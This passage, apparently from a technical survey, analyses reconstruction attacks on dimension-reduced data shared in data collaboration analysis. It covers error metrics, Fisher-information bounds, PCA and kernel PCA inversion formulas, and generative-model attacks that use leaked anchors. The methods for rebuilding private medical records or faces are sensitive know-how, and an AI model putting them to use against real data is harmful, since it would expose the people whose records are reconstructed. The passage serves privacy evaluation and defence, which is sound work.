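Normalised squared error divides the attacker's squared error by that of a constant guess *c*:

Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *c*‖²

For the five patients, with the average patient as *c*, the ratio is 250 / 750 = 0.33. The attacker has therefore removed two-thirds of the error, but the ratio does not show that this includes all of the error for patient A.

Segalini and colleagues set *c* to the midpoint of the valid range, which suits an attacker who knows only that range but can overstate the success of one who knows more. If a tenth of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest black (0), a uniform grey of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 per pixel and a black square has an error of 0.1. An attacker who returns a black square for every record therefore scores 0.4 without looking at the upload. Dividing by the error of the average record removes this effect, so the score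 reflects what the upload itself reveals.

Squared error also measures resemblance poorly. A digit shifted two pixels to the left looks the same to a person but may have a large error. Conversely, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, observe that an attacker can get a fairly low error on MNIST by drawing white, number-like squiggles on a black background. They consider squared error directly meaningful for quantities such as a patient's height or weight. Even for such quantities, a party should calculate the error separately for each column, because a column with large values, such as income, would otherwise dominate the total.

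An attacker's reconstruction can have a high total error and still expose one sensitive property. Segalini and colleagues describe an encoding that scrambles the shape of each record but preserves its distance from the average. The attacker cannot rebuild the record but learns exactly how abnormal it is, which may be the sensitive part of a medical record.

### Whether the class survives or the person

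The label-match rate is the share of rebuilt images that a separate classifier labels correctly. Suetake and colleagues used a random forest trained on 5,000 original images, which classified 350 rebuilt ones, 50 for each digit. They call the score reconstruction accuracy, but it does not use pixel distances or otherwise compare a rebuilt image with its original.

With UMAP at *q* = 4, the rate was exactly the trivial level of one in seven, with no visible variation over 30 trials. It can fall even lower because the attacker learned only from leaked 0s, 1s and 2s. If its decoder turns every record into something like a 0, the rate is zero. A low rate may therefore reflect the narrow range of the leaked anchors more than the strength of the compression.

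Even perfect reconstructions would score below 100%, because the forest also makes mistakes on originals. A forest that Suetake and colleagues trained on 6,400 digits reached 94.1%, so perfect reconstructions would probably score in the low nineties. PCA's 83.4% at *q* = 64 is therefore closer to the maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests.

The main problem is that the rate measures whether a rebuilt image keeps its class, which the analyst already knows from the labels. An analyst could download one clear picture of each digit, return the picture of a 7 for every record labelled 7, and score close to the maximum without using the compressed records or learning how any particular person wrote a 7. Suetake and colleagues did not use the labels in their attacks, so their rates do reflect information in the compressed records, but the analyst already had some of that information. On Fashion-MNIST,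 a set of clothing images, they noted that the rebuilt images tended to keep the pattern of the class and lose the details of the item.

The label-match rate can also make a successful attack look like a failure. In the smile-detection task, a rebuilt face could be recognisable but blurred around the mouth, and a smile classifier would then be right only about half the time.

Researchers have met the same difficulty with model inversion, in which an attacker rebuilds training images from a trained model, even though each class there is a particular person and matching the class should be a much better test. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) shows rebuilt faces that lack the target's visual features but that the standard evaluation classifier still counts as successes with high confidence. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) adds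 that such scores depend on how similar the evaluation classifier is to the model under attack.

A party can check with little computation whether an attacker has recovered a specific 7 or only a typical one. For each rebuilt 7, it finds the closest of its own original 7s and checks whether that is the one the attacker was trying to rebuild. If the party holds ten 7s, random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and an attacker who returns a typical 7 would do no better.

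Nosaka and colleagues apply this idea to faces with identity linkage, the percentage of line-ups in which the reference photograph closest to the rebuilt face shows the right person. They ran 1,000 line-ups but used only 100 rebuilt faces, so small differences in the percentage mean little.

The 10% chance level depends on the size of the line-up. An attacker searching a whole city would be less likely to guess correctly, while one who knew that the patient was one of three people on a ward would have a 33% chance. On the first dataset, the maximum linkage was only 55.7%, even with exact recovery of the retained numbers, so a protected release with 30% linkage gives the attacker 44% of the possible gain over chance.

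Linkage is the measure closest to what most people fear from a leaked photograph. It requires a good matcher and outside reference data, which exist for faces but often not for blood tests.

### Why the best attack tried gives only a lower limit

All these scores come from particular attacks, so they put a lower limit on the leakage but no upper limit. If the best attack that a party tries has a normalised squared error of 0.4, an attacker can do at least that well, and a better attack may reach 0.1. Nosaka and colleagues state this limitation about their own results, and Suetake and colleagues leave stronger attacks as an open problem.

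The gap may be large. Suetake and colleagues reported the best of three attacks: a linear regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and an approximate inverse of the estimated map. Each attack had only the 300 leaked anchors, but a colluding party could supply all 1,000.

The strongest reconstruction method also changes with the setting. Hwang and colleagues compared a trained neural network with a search for the most plausible image whose encoding matches the upload. The search did better when the encoding had more numbers than the image, and the network did better when the encoding had fewer. Testing only the search on a reduced representation would therefore have underestimated the risk.

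For this reason, *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats a limited set of attacks as an unreliable test of privacy. It cites encodings that seemed private until other researchers broke them, such as NeuraCrypt, which passes images through a secret random neural network.

### What a formal bound needs

A formal bound guarantees that no attack can have an error below some value. If the bound is 0.05 and the best attack tried has an error of 0.2, the lowest error any attack can achieve is between 0.05 and 0.2.

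A lower bound on reconstruction error has to be an average over the population, because an attack that ignores the upload and always returns the same record has zero error on that record. The bound must also account for what the attacker knows about the population, since an attacker who returns the average record has limited error however little the upload reveals.

Maeng and colleagues based their bound on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of an output changes when the input changes slightly. If a small change in a pixel moves the upload by much more than the noise in it, the attacker can determine that pixel closely, and the Fisher information is high. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each uploaded number, the Fisher information matrix is *J*ᵀ*J*/σ², where *J* holds the rates at which the uploaded numbers change with the features. Dividing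 the sum of its diagonal by *d* gives a single number, dFIL. The bound is

average squared error per feature ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + *P*).

*P* represents prior knowledge. It is large when the population is tightly constrained and the attacker can guess well without the upload.

For 784 independent Gaussian features, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.09, so *P* is 1/0.09. If a linear map with perpendicular columns of unit length reduces the features to 16 numbers, and each number gets noise with standard deviation σ, dFIL is 16/(784σ²). The bound is 0.076 at σ = 0.1, 0.005 at σ = 0.01, and zero with no noise.

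The zero results from a weakness in the formula. A noiseless map to 16 numbers still discards 768 directions, and here the attacker can learn nothing about them. But the formula adds up the Fisher information over all directions before taking the inverse, so unlimited precision in 16 directions makes the bound zero despite complete ignorance in the rest. The parties' reduction maps are normally noiseless, so the 2023 bound guarantees them no protection unless they add noise.

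Hwang and colleagues removed this requirement in August 2026 by treating each direction separately. If the columns of *U* span the directions that the map discards, and *S* is the matrix form of the attacker's prior knowledge, then

average squared error per feature ≥ (1/*d*) Tr((*U*ᵀ*SU*)⁻¹),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the example this gives 768/784 × 0.09 = 0.088 without any noise. It holds even if the attacker knows the map and the population exactly, so it covers the level 5 attacker. For Gaussian data and a linear map, the best attack matches the bound exactly.

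Real records are less favourable than this example. Neighbouring pixels vary together, so 16 well-chosen numbers capture far more than 16/784 of the variation, and discarding a pixel that is always black protects nothing. Hwang and colleagues therefore also take the logarithm of the ratio between the bound and its value for an upload that reveals nothing. Zero means the upload has not made reconstruction any easier.

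The noise-free bound is zero if the map discards no direction consistently across records. A linear map with *q* < *d* always discards the same directions, but a nonlinear map may discard different ones for different records and so may lose none on average. Some nonlinear maps could therefore resist every attack tried and still have no useful bound. The formula also requires the map to have well-defined rates of change, which a standard UMAP embedding does not readily provide.

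On real data, the bound's reliability also depends on how well prior knowledge is estimated. Maeng and colleagues estimated prior knowledge from images with a little added noise. When they made that noise very small on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, an attack achieved a lower error than the bound allowed. They suspect that their estimate of the population failed.

A secret random rotation may also protect data, as noise and discarded directions can. Segalini and colleagues proved bounds that rely on such a rotation, assuming that the encoding makes the data perfectly Gaussian. In data collaboration analysis, leaked anchors could expose such a rotation.

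Because these bounds are averages, some records can fall below them, as patient A would. Maeng and colleagues suggest calculating dFIL for each record to find the vulnerable ones. This does not work for a linear map, because its rates of change are the same for every record. A party using PCA already has its map, its average and the original records, so it can instead run the level 5 attack on its own data and see which records are reconstructed most accurately.

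## Reducing with PCA

A party that reduces its data with PCA can find out how well an attacker would rebuild its records, on average, without running an attack, because the calculation that produces the reduction map also gives the average reconstruction error.

### Finding the map

The five patients from the earlier example have two laboratory values each: A (62, 56), B (55, 30), C (39, 42), D (51, 33) and E (43, 39). PCA reduces each patient's two values to one number in four steps.

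1. Centre the data. The party subtracts the average patient (50, 40) from each record, which leaves A (12, 16), B (5, −10), C (−11, 2), D (1, −7) and E (−7, −1).
2. Calculate the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the average squared difference for each feature, here 68 and 82. The other entries hold the average product of the two differences, here 24, which is positive because patients with a high first value tend to have a high second one.
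3. Find the eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (0.6, 0.8) gives (60, 80), which is 100 times the same direction. The stretch factor, 100, is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the records along that direction. The other eigenvector is (0.8, −0.6), with eigenvalue 50.
4. Keep the *q* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of *F*, and multiply the records by *F*. With *q* = 1, patient A becomes 0.6 × 62 + 0.8 × 56 = 82, or 20 if the party uploads centred data.

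The eigenvalues add up to 150, the same as the variances of the original features (68 + 82). PCA preserves this total variance but divides it among new directions as unevenly as possible.

### The error equals the discarded eigenvalues

An attacker with all the anchors can calculate *F*, and the worst case is that it also has the party's average record, *μ*. Imakura and colleagues rebuild the records from the upload *X̃* = *XF* with the formula

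*X′* = *X̃F*† + 1*μ*ᵀ(*I* − *FF*†).

Here *F*† is the pseudo-inverse of *F*, which for PCA is *F*ᵀ, *I* is the identity matrix, and 1 is a column of ones. The term *X̃F*† recovers the part of each record that lies in the retained directions. The rest of the formula fills in the discarded directions with the party's average, because the attacker has no better estimate. For patient A the two parts, (49.2, 65.6) and (12.8, −9.6), add up to (62, 56), the exact record.

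Some parties multiply *F* by a secret invertible matrix *E* to mix its columns. But (*FE*)(*FE*)† equals *FF*†, so an attacker who has worked out *FE* can rebuild exactly the same records as one who knows *F*.

The error follows in three lines. Written as a column, one rebuilt record is *x′* = *FF*ᵀ*x* + (*I* − *FF*ᵀ)*μ*, so

*x* − *x′* = (*I* − *FF*ᵀ)(*x* − *μ*).

The matrix *I* − *FF*ᵀ removes everything that lies in the retained directions. What remains is the record's difference from the average along the discarded eigenvectors *v*₍q+1₎ to *v*₍d₎. These are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared error is the sum of the squared differences along each of them. Averaged over the party's records, the squared difference along an eigenvector is its eigenvalue λ. Therefore

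average squared error = λ₍q+1₎ + λ₍q+2₎ + … + λ₍d₎.

The errors for the five patients were 0, 10, 10, 5 and 5, so the average squared error is 250/5 = 50, which equals the discarded eigenvalue.

Suppose a larger dataset has five features, and its eigenvalues are 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1. An attacker who ignores the upload and always guesses the average record has an average squared error of 100, the sum of the eigenvalues.

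| *q* | Discarded eigenvalues | Average squared error | Typical error (square root) | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 10, 4, 1 | 40 | 6.3 | 60% |
| 2 | 10, 4, 1 | 15 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 99% |

Analysts often choose *q* so that PCA keeps 95% of the variance. If they share the reduced data, an attacker who has the map and the average can reconstruct the original data with 95% less squared error than without the upload.

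If an attacker doesn't know the average *μ* and chooses the shortest record that fits the reduced data, the average squared error grows by the squared length of the part of *μ* outside the retained directions. For the five patients, that part has length 16, so the error rises from 50 to 306. This protection is weak because an attacker can often estimate the average from similar public records.

Zhang, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024) prove in *Optimal Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that, for any data, no set of *q* directions gives a smaller error than the first *q* principal components when the reconstruction is a linear projection. PCA is therefore the linear map that most helps an attacker who reconstructs the data this way.

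After centring, 100 records span at most 99 directions, however many features they have. So if a party with 100 digit images keeps 99 of the original 784 dimensions, it discards only zero eigenvalues, and an attacker with the map and the average can rebuild all the images perfectly. In Imakura and Sakurai's cancer test, where each party has 19 patients, 18 numbers per patient would be enough for perfect reconstruction. The party fits its map to the records it uploads, so the eigenvalues measure the risk to those records. An attacker would usually reconstruct new records from the same population less accurately.

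### Variance is not class information

Neither PCA nor the formula for the error uses the labels. A direction with large variance can be useless for classification, while one with small variance can be all that a classifier needs.

Suppose a party has equal numbers of healthy and sick patients and records their weight and a hormone level. Weight has a standard deviation of 15 kg in both groups. The hormone level averages 4 in healthy patients and 6 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, and is unrelated to weight. The variance of weight is 225. The variance of the hormone level is 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from differences within the groups and 1 from the difference between them.

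With *q* = 1, PCA keeps the weight and drops the hormone level. A classifier that receives only the weight is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. One that received the hormone level could label everyone with a level above 5 as sick and be right about 98% of the time.

Dropping the hormone level protects the patients very little. The attacker recovers every weight exactly and guesses 5 for every hormone level, which gives an average squared error of 1.25, or 0.6% of the total variance. Since the analyst also has the labels in plain form, it can instead guess 4 for healthy patients and 6 for sick ones. That reduces the error to 0.25, so the labels account for four-fifths of the variance in the withheld feature.

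If the party kept only the hormone level instead, *q* would still be 1 and the classifier would be right 98% of the time. The attacker would know nothing about anyone's weight but would know every hormone level, which may well be the more sensitive of the two.

The choice between these releases can depend on the units. If the party recorded weight in tonnes, the variance of weight would be 0.000225, and PCA would keep the hormone level instead. Many analysts avoid this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation before running PCA. In this example, that makes the two variances equal, so PCA has no basis for choosing between the features. Standardising removes the effect of units, but PCA still doesn't take into account which feature separates the classes.

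A reduction method can favor information that helps the prediction only if it uses the labels. In their access-control test, Nguyen and colleagues also trained the compression to preserve who had permission to enter. On the Yale B dataset, which has 38 people, half of them with permission, reducing each 28,224-pixel photograph to one number gave 97% accuracy, and five numbers gave 100%. On AT&T, a smaller dataset with 40 people, one number gave 77% and seven gave 96%. The task was easier because the test photographs showed the same people as the training photographs. Still, a yes-or-no decision requires little information, and a method trained on the labels can learn to keep that information. Data collaboration analysis allows parties to use such methods because the analyst does not need to know how a party built its map.

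### Why accuracy usually levels off first

A joint classifier trained on compressed digits rarely does much better than one trained on the originals, which also makes mistakes because some digits are ambiguous and the training set is limited. Once the retained components separate the classes about as well as the original data does, adding more does little to improve accuracy. With only 1,000 training records, adding more can even lower accuracy, because each extra component makes it easier for the classifier to fit chance patterns in the sample.

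Reconstruction, by contrast, keeps improving with each dimension shared. The attacker's average squared error falls by the next eigenvalue each time and reaches zero only when the shared dimensions capture all the variance in the data.

The kind of detail also changes as *q* grows. Zhang and colleagues displayed the principal components of MNIST as images. The first few look like digits, while later ones contain increasingly fine patterns. The broad shapes provide much of the information needed to tell a 0 from a 1. The fine patterns probably reveal more about how one person writes a 7, which a digit classifier can ignore but an attacker wants.

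A label also carries much less information than an image of a digit. With ten possible values, it carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. This helps explain why Suetake and colleagues saw accuracy rise far less than the share of recognisable rebuilt images between *q* = 16 and *q* = 64.

The hormone example is an exception to this pattern. The first dimension lets the attacker recover 99.4% of the variance but gives only 50% accuracy, and adding the second raises accuracy to 98%. A party whose accuracy stays low as it adds dimensions therefore can't conclude that more won't help. The signal may lie in a direction with little variance, in which case a method that uses the labels would probably find it with a smaller *q*.

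### Why *q* alone does not measure privacy

The discarded eigenvalues give the reconstruction error of an attacker who fills in each missing direction with its average. An attacker who knows more about what real records look like can fill in the missing directions more accurately.

Suppose every record has the form (*t*, *t*²), with *t* spread evenly between −1 and 1. PCA at *q* = 1 keeps *t*. The variance of *t*² is 4/45, or about 0.09, so the formula gives an average squared error of 0.09 for the attacker. For the record (0.5, 0.25), the upload is 0.5 and the linear reconstruction is (0.5, 0.33), where 0.33 is the average of *t*². But an attacker who knows that the records lie on this curve can square 0.5 to get 0.25, and can rebuild every other record exactly in the same way.

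This works because no two records on the curve have the same *t*. If the party had kept *t*² instead, (0.5, 0.25) and (−0.5, 0.25) would both have become 0.25, and an attacker who knew the curve could not have worked out which was the original. Privacy therefore depends on whether different plausible records still have different values after compression.

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has values, and its classical results assume that most of the values are zero in some representation. Bora and colleagues replaced that assumption with a neural network *G* that turns *k* numbers into a realistic record. The attacker looks for the *k* numbers *z* whose output, *G*(*z*), matches the upload once compressed, and takes that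 output as its reconstruction *x̂*. They proved that for a random Gaussian map with *q* of the order of *kℓ* log *d*, where *ℓ* is the number of layers in *G*, the following holds with high probability:

‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ 6 min‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖ + 3‖*η*‖ + 2*e*.

The minimum is the distance from the true record to the most similar record that *G* can produce, *η* is any noise in the upload, and *e* is the amount by which the search missed the best match. Without noise, and with a perfect search, the error is at most six times the minimum. The number of measurements needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features *d*, and depends mainly on *k*, roughly the number of ways in which realistic records can differ. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of *kℓ* log *d*, so a party can't use it to calculate a safe *q*.

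The proof rests on a condition that makes the example of the curve precise. For every two records *x*₁ and *x*₂ that *G* can produce,

‖*F*ᵀ(*x*₁ − *x*₂)‖ ≥ *γ*‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ − *δ*,

where *γ* is a positive constant and *δ* a small allowance. In other words, compression must not bring clearly different records too close together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the map need not preserve all directions, as that would take about as many measurements as there are features. It only has to preserve distances among the records that the generator can produce.

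Bora and colleagues proved that random Gaussian maps meet this condition. Their theorem does not cover a party's PCA map, which is not random. *How many measurements are enough?* (2025) notes that most recovery guarantees for general models of the data are also limited to random measurements. It extends them to maps that sample the rows of a fixed orthogonal transform, such as the Fourier transform, but this does not cover PCA either. However, a map that meets the condition allows a good reconstruction even if it is not random. If a PCA map satisfies the condition with *γ* = 0.5 and no allowance, the error of a noise-free reconstruction is at most 4/*γ* + 1 = 9 times the distance from the true record to the nearest record from *G*.

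A party can roughly estimate *γ* from its own data. For each pair of records (4,950 pairs for 100 records), it divides the distance after compression by the distance before. The smallest ratio is an upper limit on *γ* for records of this kind. If that ratio is large, an attacker with a good model could probably tell all the records apart.

Bora and colleagues tested a generator with *k* = 20 on MNIST. With 25 random measurements per digit, its error was as low as that of Lasso, a standard method that assumes mostly blank pixels, with 400. The generator's error stopped falling beyond about 100 measurements because it could not reproduce every real digit exactly, and Lasso was more accurate only with more than 500. The generator's accuracy was therefore limited by the quality of the model, and models have improved a great deal since 2017.

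### What a better model recovers from PCA

Zhang and colleagues show how much. Their paper is about designing measurements for cameras and microscopes and doesn't mention attackers, but one of their tests is exactly a PCA attack at level 5 with a learned model of the data. They trained a neural network on nearly 60,000 digits to remove noise. To rebuild a digit, their algorithm starts from a noisy image and improves it in small steps. At each step, it uses the network to make the image more plausible in the directions that PCA discarded, and moves the image's values in the retained directions towards the numbers in the upload. The table gives the average squared error per digit, summed over the 784 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

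| Numbers per digit | Random map, 2017 generator | PCA map, 2024 denoiser | Typical pixel error with PCA and the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17.2 | 4.31 | 7.4% of the brightness range |
| 50 | 8.9 | 1.59 | 4.5% |
| 250 | 6.2 | 0.13 | 1.3% |

Both the map and the model changed between the two columns of errors, so the improvement is not all due to the model. But Zhang and colleagues also compared reconstructions from the same *q* PCA numbers, and the denoiser did considerably better than linear projection. The sum of discarded eigenvalues therefore overstates the minimum reconstruction error for images. It equals that minimum only when the data are Gaussian.

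Reconstruction can keep improving after accuracy has levelled off. At *q* = 25, Imakura and colleagues were already within a point of the accuracy on the pooled originals, but the denoiser's squared error fell 33-fold between 25 and 250 numbers. A party with 100 digits could not use 250 numbers, since its data have only 99 directions, but a large hospital could.

The test favoured the attacker, who knew the map exactly and had tens of thousands of digits from the same collection as the private ones. The computation took only about ten hours on four graphics processors. An attacker would find it much harder to collect as many records of a rare disease.

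A learned model can also produce convincing pictures that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that rebuilt faces looked realistic even at low *q* but came to resemble the originals only as *q* grew. Averaging many pictures generated for the same record gives the lowest squared error but a blurry face. A single picture is sharp, but if the model is accurate, its expected squared error is exactly twice that of the average, because the picture and the true record vary independently around the same mean. The sharp face would therefore count as the worse attack by squared error, even if a person found it easier to recognise.

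How much an attacker can recover also depends on how uncertain the data were before the release. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, prove a lower limit on reconstruction error based on the number of bits that a release reveals about a record and the entropy of the population, which measures how unpredictable its records are. They study models trained with added noise, which keeps the number of bits small. A noise-free upload has no such limit, even if it has few dimensions. Sixteen 32-bit numbers can carry 512 bits, while 16 bits are enough to give each of the 60,000 MNIST training digits its own code.

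### Evidence from split learning and split inference

An early test of PCA as a defence used split learning, where each party runs the first layers of a neural network and sends their outputs to a server. Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, studied a malicious server that steers a party's layers towards outputs it can decode. They found that adding differentially private noise to the party's training only delayed the attack. They then used PCA to compress photographs of celebrities' faces to 4 or 2 components before training a model to classify each person as male or female. The celebrities were no longer identifiable in the reconstructed images, though Gawron and Stubbings warned that some remaining features might be unique to individuals.

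The test is now mainly of historical interest. The pictures were judged by eye, and the paper does not report the classifier's accuracy after compression, so the test does not show whether the compressed data was still useful. The attack also recovered images through the trained network, without a modern image generator to fill in what PCA had removed.

More recent attacks do use such generators. They target split inference, in which a device runs the first part of a trained network and sends the intermediate features to a server that runs the rest. The device's layers play the same role as a party's reduction map. In *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025), the attacker has the device's layers and Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and searches for a realistic image whose features match those the device sent. The attack rebuilt high-quality images from deep layers of two widely used vision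 networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and also succeeded against two existing defences. Because the generator was not specific to the private images, attackers may no longer need a reference dataset from the same population, at least for photographs.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, gave the attacker only 4,096 images and their features, without access to the layers that produced them. In data collaboration analysis, leaked anchors would supply such pairs. A separate classifier recognised the main object in 71.3% of the images rebuilt from an early layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and in 36.8% of those rebuilt from a deep layer. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, estimate which parts of an image the features leave uncertain and generate plausible detail there. Their method outperformed earlier ones, and its advantage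 remained, and mostly grew, when the features had been compressed or defended.

The method behind these results carries over to PCA better than the size of the effects does. Features from such networks contain tens of thousands of numbers or more per image, while a party that sends 16 numbers gives the generator far less information.

Some tests of compressed data had reassuring results. In *FedPix* (2026), the attacker knew the learned compression map completely and trained a network to reverse it, but the typical pixel error was about a fifth of the brightness range on both blood-cell and clothing images. The rebuilt images may have looked closer to the originals than this error suggests, because they scored only 0.11 and 0.08 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) found a similar pixel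 error, 0.20 to 0.23, and low structural similarity for colour photographs rebuilt from shared representations. The *FedPix* attacker minimised pixel error, which tends to produce a blurred compromise between the possible images, so neither result rules out a better reconstruction by an attacker with a strong generator.

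## Reducing with kernel PCA or UMAP

An attacker with enough leaked anchors can reverse a PCA map with a single matrix. This does not work for kernel PCA and UMAP, the two nonlinear methods that Suetake and colleagues tested alongside PCA, because the same change in a feature affects their output differently in different parts of the data. The attacker has to approximate the inverse or learn it from examples. How much harder this is depends on the method and its settings, and with some settings kernel PCA is almost as easy to reverse as PCA.

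### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA runs PCA on the similarities between records instead of on their features. The party first chooses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is the bandwidth. The value is 1 for identical records, and it falls to 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ.

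A kernel value is also the dot product of two vectors, φ(*x*) and φ(*y*), in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The party never has to calculate these vectors, because PCA can work from their dot products alone. As N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, set out the method, a party with *m* records does the following:

1. It fills an *m* × *m* kernel matrix with the similarity of every pair of records.
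2. It centres the matrix by subtracting from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adding the overall average. This moves the average of the φ vectors to the origin, just as PCA subtracts the average record.
3. It finds the unit-length eigenvectors with the *q* largest eigenvalues and divides each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each result holds one weight per record.
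4. To compress a record, it calculates the record's similarity to each of the *m* records, centres these similarities in the same way, and adds them up using the weights from step 3. Each set of weights gives one of the *q* numbers.

Kernel PCA can separate groups that PCA cannot. N'konzi and Klus generated points on two nested circles with radii of 1 and 0.3. PCA only rotates the points, so a straight line still cannot separate the circles, but one can after kernel PCA with two components.

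Because of step 4, the map contains the original records, since the party needs all the records it built the map from whenever it compresses a new one. Someone who steals a kernel PCA map can therefore read the records directly, without having to reconstruct them from the upload as they would with a stolen PCA matrix.

### A wide bandwidth turns kernel PCA into PCA

Suppose a party has three records with a single feature, whose values are −1, 0 and 1. PCA would leave these values unchanged and give a new record of 2 a score of 2. Kernel PCA's first component depends on the bandwidth:

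| Bandwidth σ | Two eigenvalues | Score of the record 1 | Score of the new record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.86 and 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.077 and 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

At σ = 1, the value 2 scores lower than the value 1, and a value of 10 would score almost 0, the same as the value 0. An attacker who received only this score could not tell 0 from 10. At σ = 5, the value 2 scores nearly twice as high as the value 1, so the component is close to PCA's apart from its scale. The first eigenvalue accounts for 99% of the total, which is consistent with data that has only one real direction.

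The reason is that exp(−*u*) is close to 1 − *u* when *u* is small. If σ is much larger than the distances between records, then

*k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ≈ 1 − ‖*x*ᵢ‖²/2σ² − ‖*x*ⱼ‖²/2σ² + *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ/σ².

Centring removes the 1 and the two squared lengths, because each is constant along a row or a column. This leaves the dot product of the two centred records, divided by σ². PCA's scores follow from the eigenvectors of the matrix of these dot products, so kernel PCA returns the PCA scores divided by σ. In the example, dividing PCA's eigenvalue of 2 by 25 gives 0.08, close to the 0.077 in the table.

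If a party sets a wide kernel bandwidth, kernel PCA is effectively linear, so an attacker can treat the upload as a PCA upload and expect roughly the same reconstruction error.

Kernel PCA can come close to ordinary PCA even when the bandwidth is not very wide. Suetake and colleagues used the median heuristic, a common rule that sets the bandwidth from the median distance between records. In data with many features, most pairs of records tend to be about equally far apart, and over such a narrow range the kernel is almost linear in the squared distance. If the squared distances lie between 0.5σ² and 1.5σ², for instance, the kernel falls from 0.78 to 0.47, and a straight line matches it to within 0.02. Centring the kernel matrix then gives a result close to PCA.

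A very narrow bandwidth has the opposite effect. At σ = 0.3, each record in the example resembles only itself and the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, so neither direction captures much more variance than the other. That would hinder an attacker but also leave a classifier with little to learn from.

### The pre-image problem

Reversing PCA is simple partly because every point in the retained directions corresponds to a possible record. In kernel PCA, the retained numbers describe a point in feature space that may not correspond to any record. With the Gaussian kernel, every φ(*x*) has length 1, because *k*(*x*, *x*) = 1. The midpoint between φ(*x*) and φ(*y*) has a squared length of (1 + *k*(*x*, *y*))/2, which is less than 1 unless the two records are identical. For two records 2σ apart, it is 0.57. No record maps to that midpoint, so anyone reversing the reduction can only find a record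 whose φ vector is nearby. Researchers call this the pre-image problem and have mostly studied it to remove noise from images.

Mika and colleagues (1999) looked for the record *z* whose φ(*z*) is closest to the given point. For the Gaussian kernel, *Kernel Principal Component Analysis and its Applications in Face Recognition* (2012) gives their method as a repeated update,

*z*ₜ₊₁ = Σ γᵢ *k*(*z*ₜ, *x*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ / Σ γᵢ *k*(*z*ₜ, *x*ᵢ),

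where the γᵢ depend on the compressed numbers and the weights from step 3. Each new guess is a weighted average of the original records *x*ᵢ. N'konzi and Klus note that the search is sensitive to its starting point and can be numerically unstable.

Kwok and Tsang used distances instead. Under the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance *D*² between two φ vectors is 2 − 2*k*(*x*, *y*), so it converts back to a distance between records:

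‖*x* − *y*‖² = −2σ² ln(1 − *D*²/2).

Anyone who knows an unknown record's distances to enough known records can work out where it lies. Suppose a record with two features has squared distances of 25, 65 and 45 from the known records (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 100 − 20*x* = 40, so *x* = 3, and subtracting it from the third gives *y* = 4.

Both methods rely on known original records, and the analyst has none of the party's own. In the distance method, leaked anchors could be used instead. The attacker would measure the distance between a compressed private record and each compressed anchor, convert it to the distance between the original records, and solve for the private record. It could estimate σ from pairs of anchors, because it knows their distances before and after compression. The conversion is accurate only if the *q* components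 preserve most of the distance in feature space, so a small *q* would make the reconstruction less accurate. Suetake and colleagues did not try this attack.

Bakır and colleagues learned the inverse from pairs of compressed and original records instead of relying on geometry. They used kernel ridge regression, which predicts an output from the similarity between a new input and known ones. Scikit-learn, a widely used software library, reverses kernel PCA in this way. The owner of the map can easily produce such pairs, and an attacker gets one from each leaked anchor.

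N'konzi and Klus found a formula that needs no search or training:

*x̂* = *x̄* + *X̃A*_q *z*.

Here *z* is the compressed record, *x̄* the average record, *X̃* the matrix with the centred records as its columns, and *A*_q the weights from step 3. They proved that no other decoder made of one constant and one matrix has a smaller squared error on the records that built the map. They also proved that it rebuilds those records perfectly if the party keeps every component. For example, it can rebuild 100 records perfectly from 99 components, as PCA can.

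The attacker cannot use the formula because it contains the private records. But a linear regression on leaked anchors estimates a decoder of the same form, which helps explain why linear regression was the strongest attack on kernel PCA in Suetake and colleagues' test.

### How much a decoder recovers from kernel PCA

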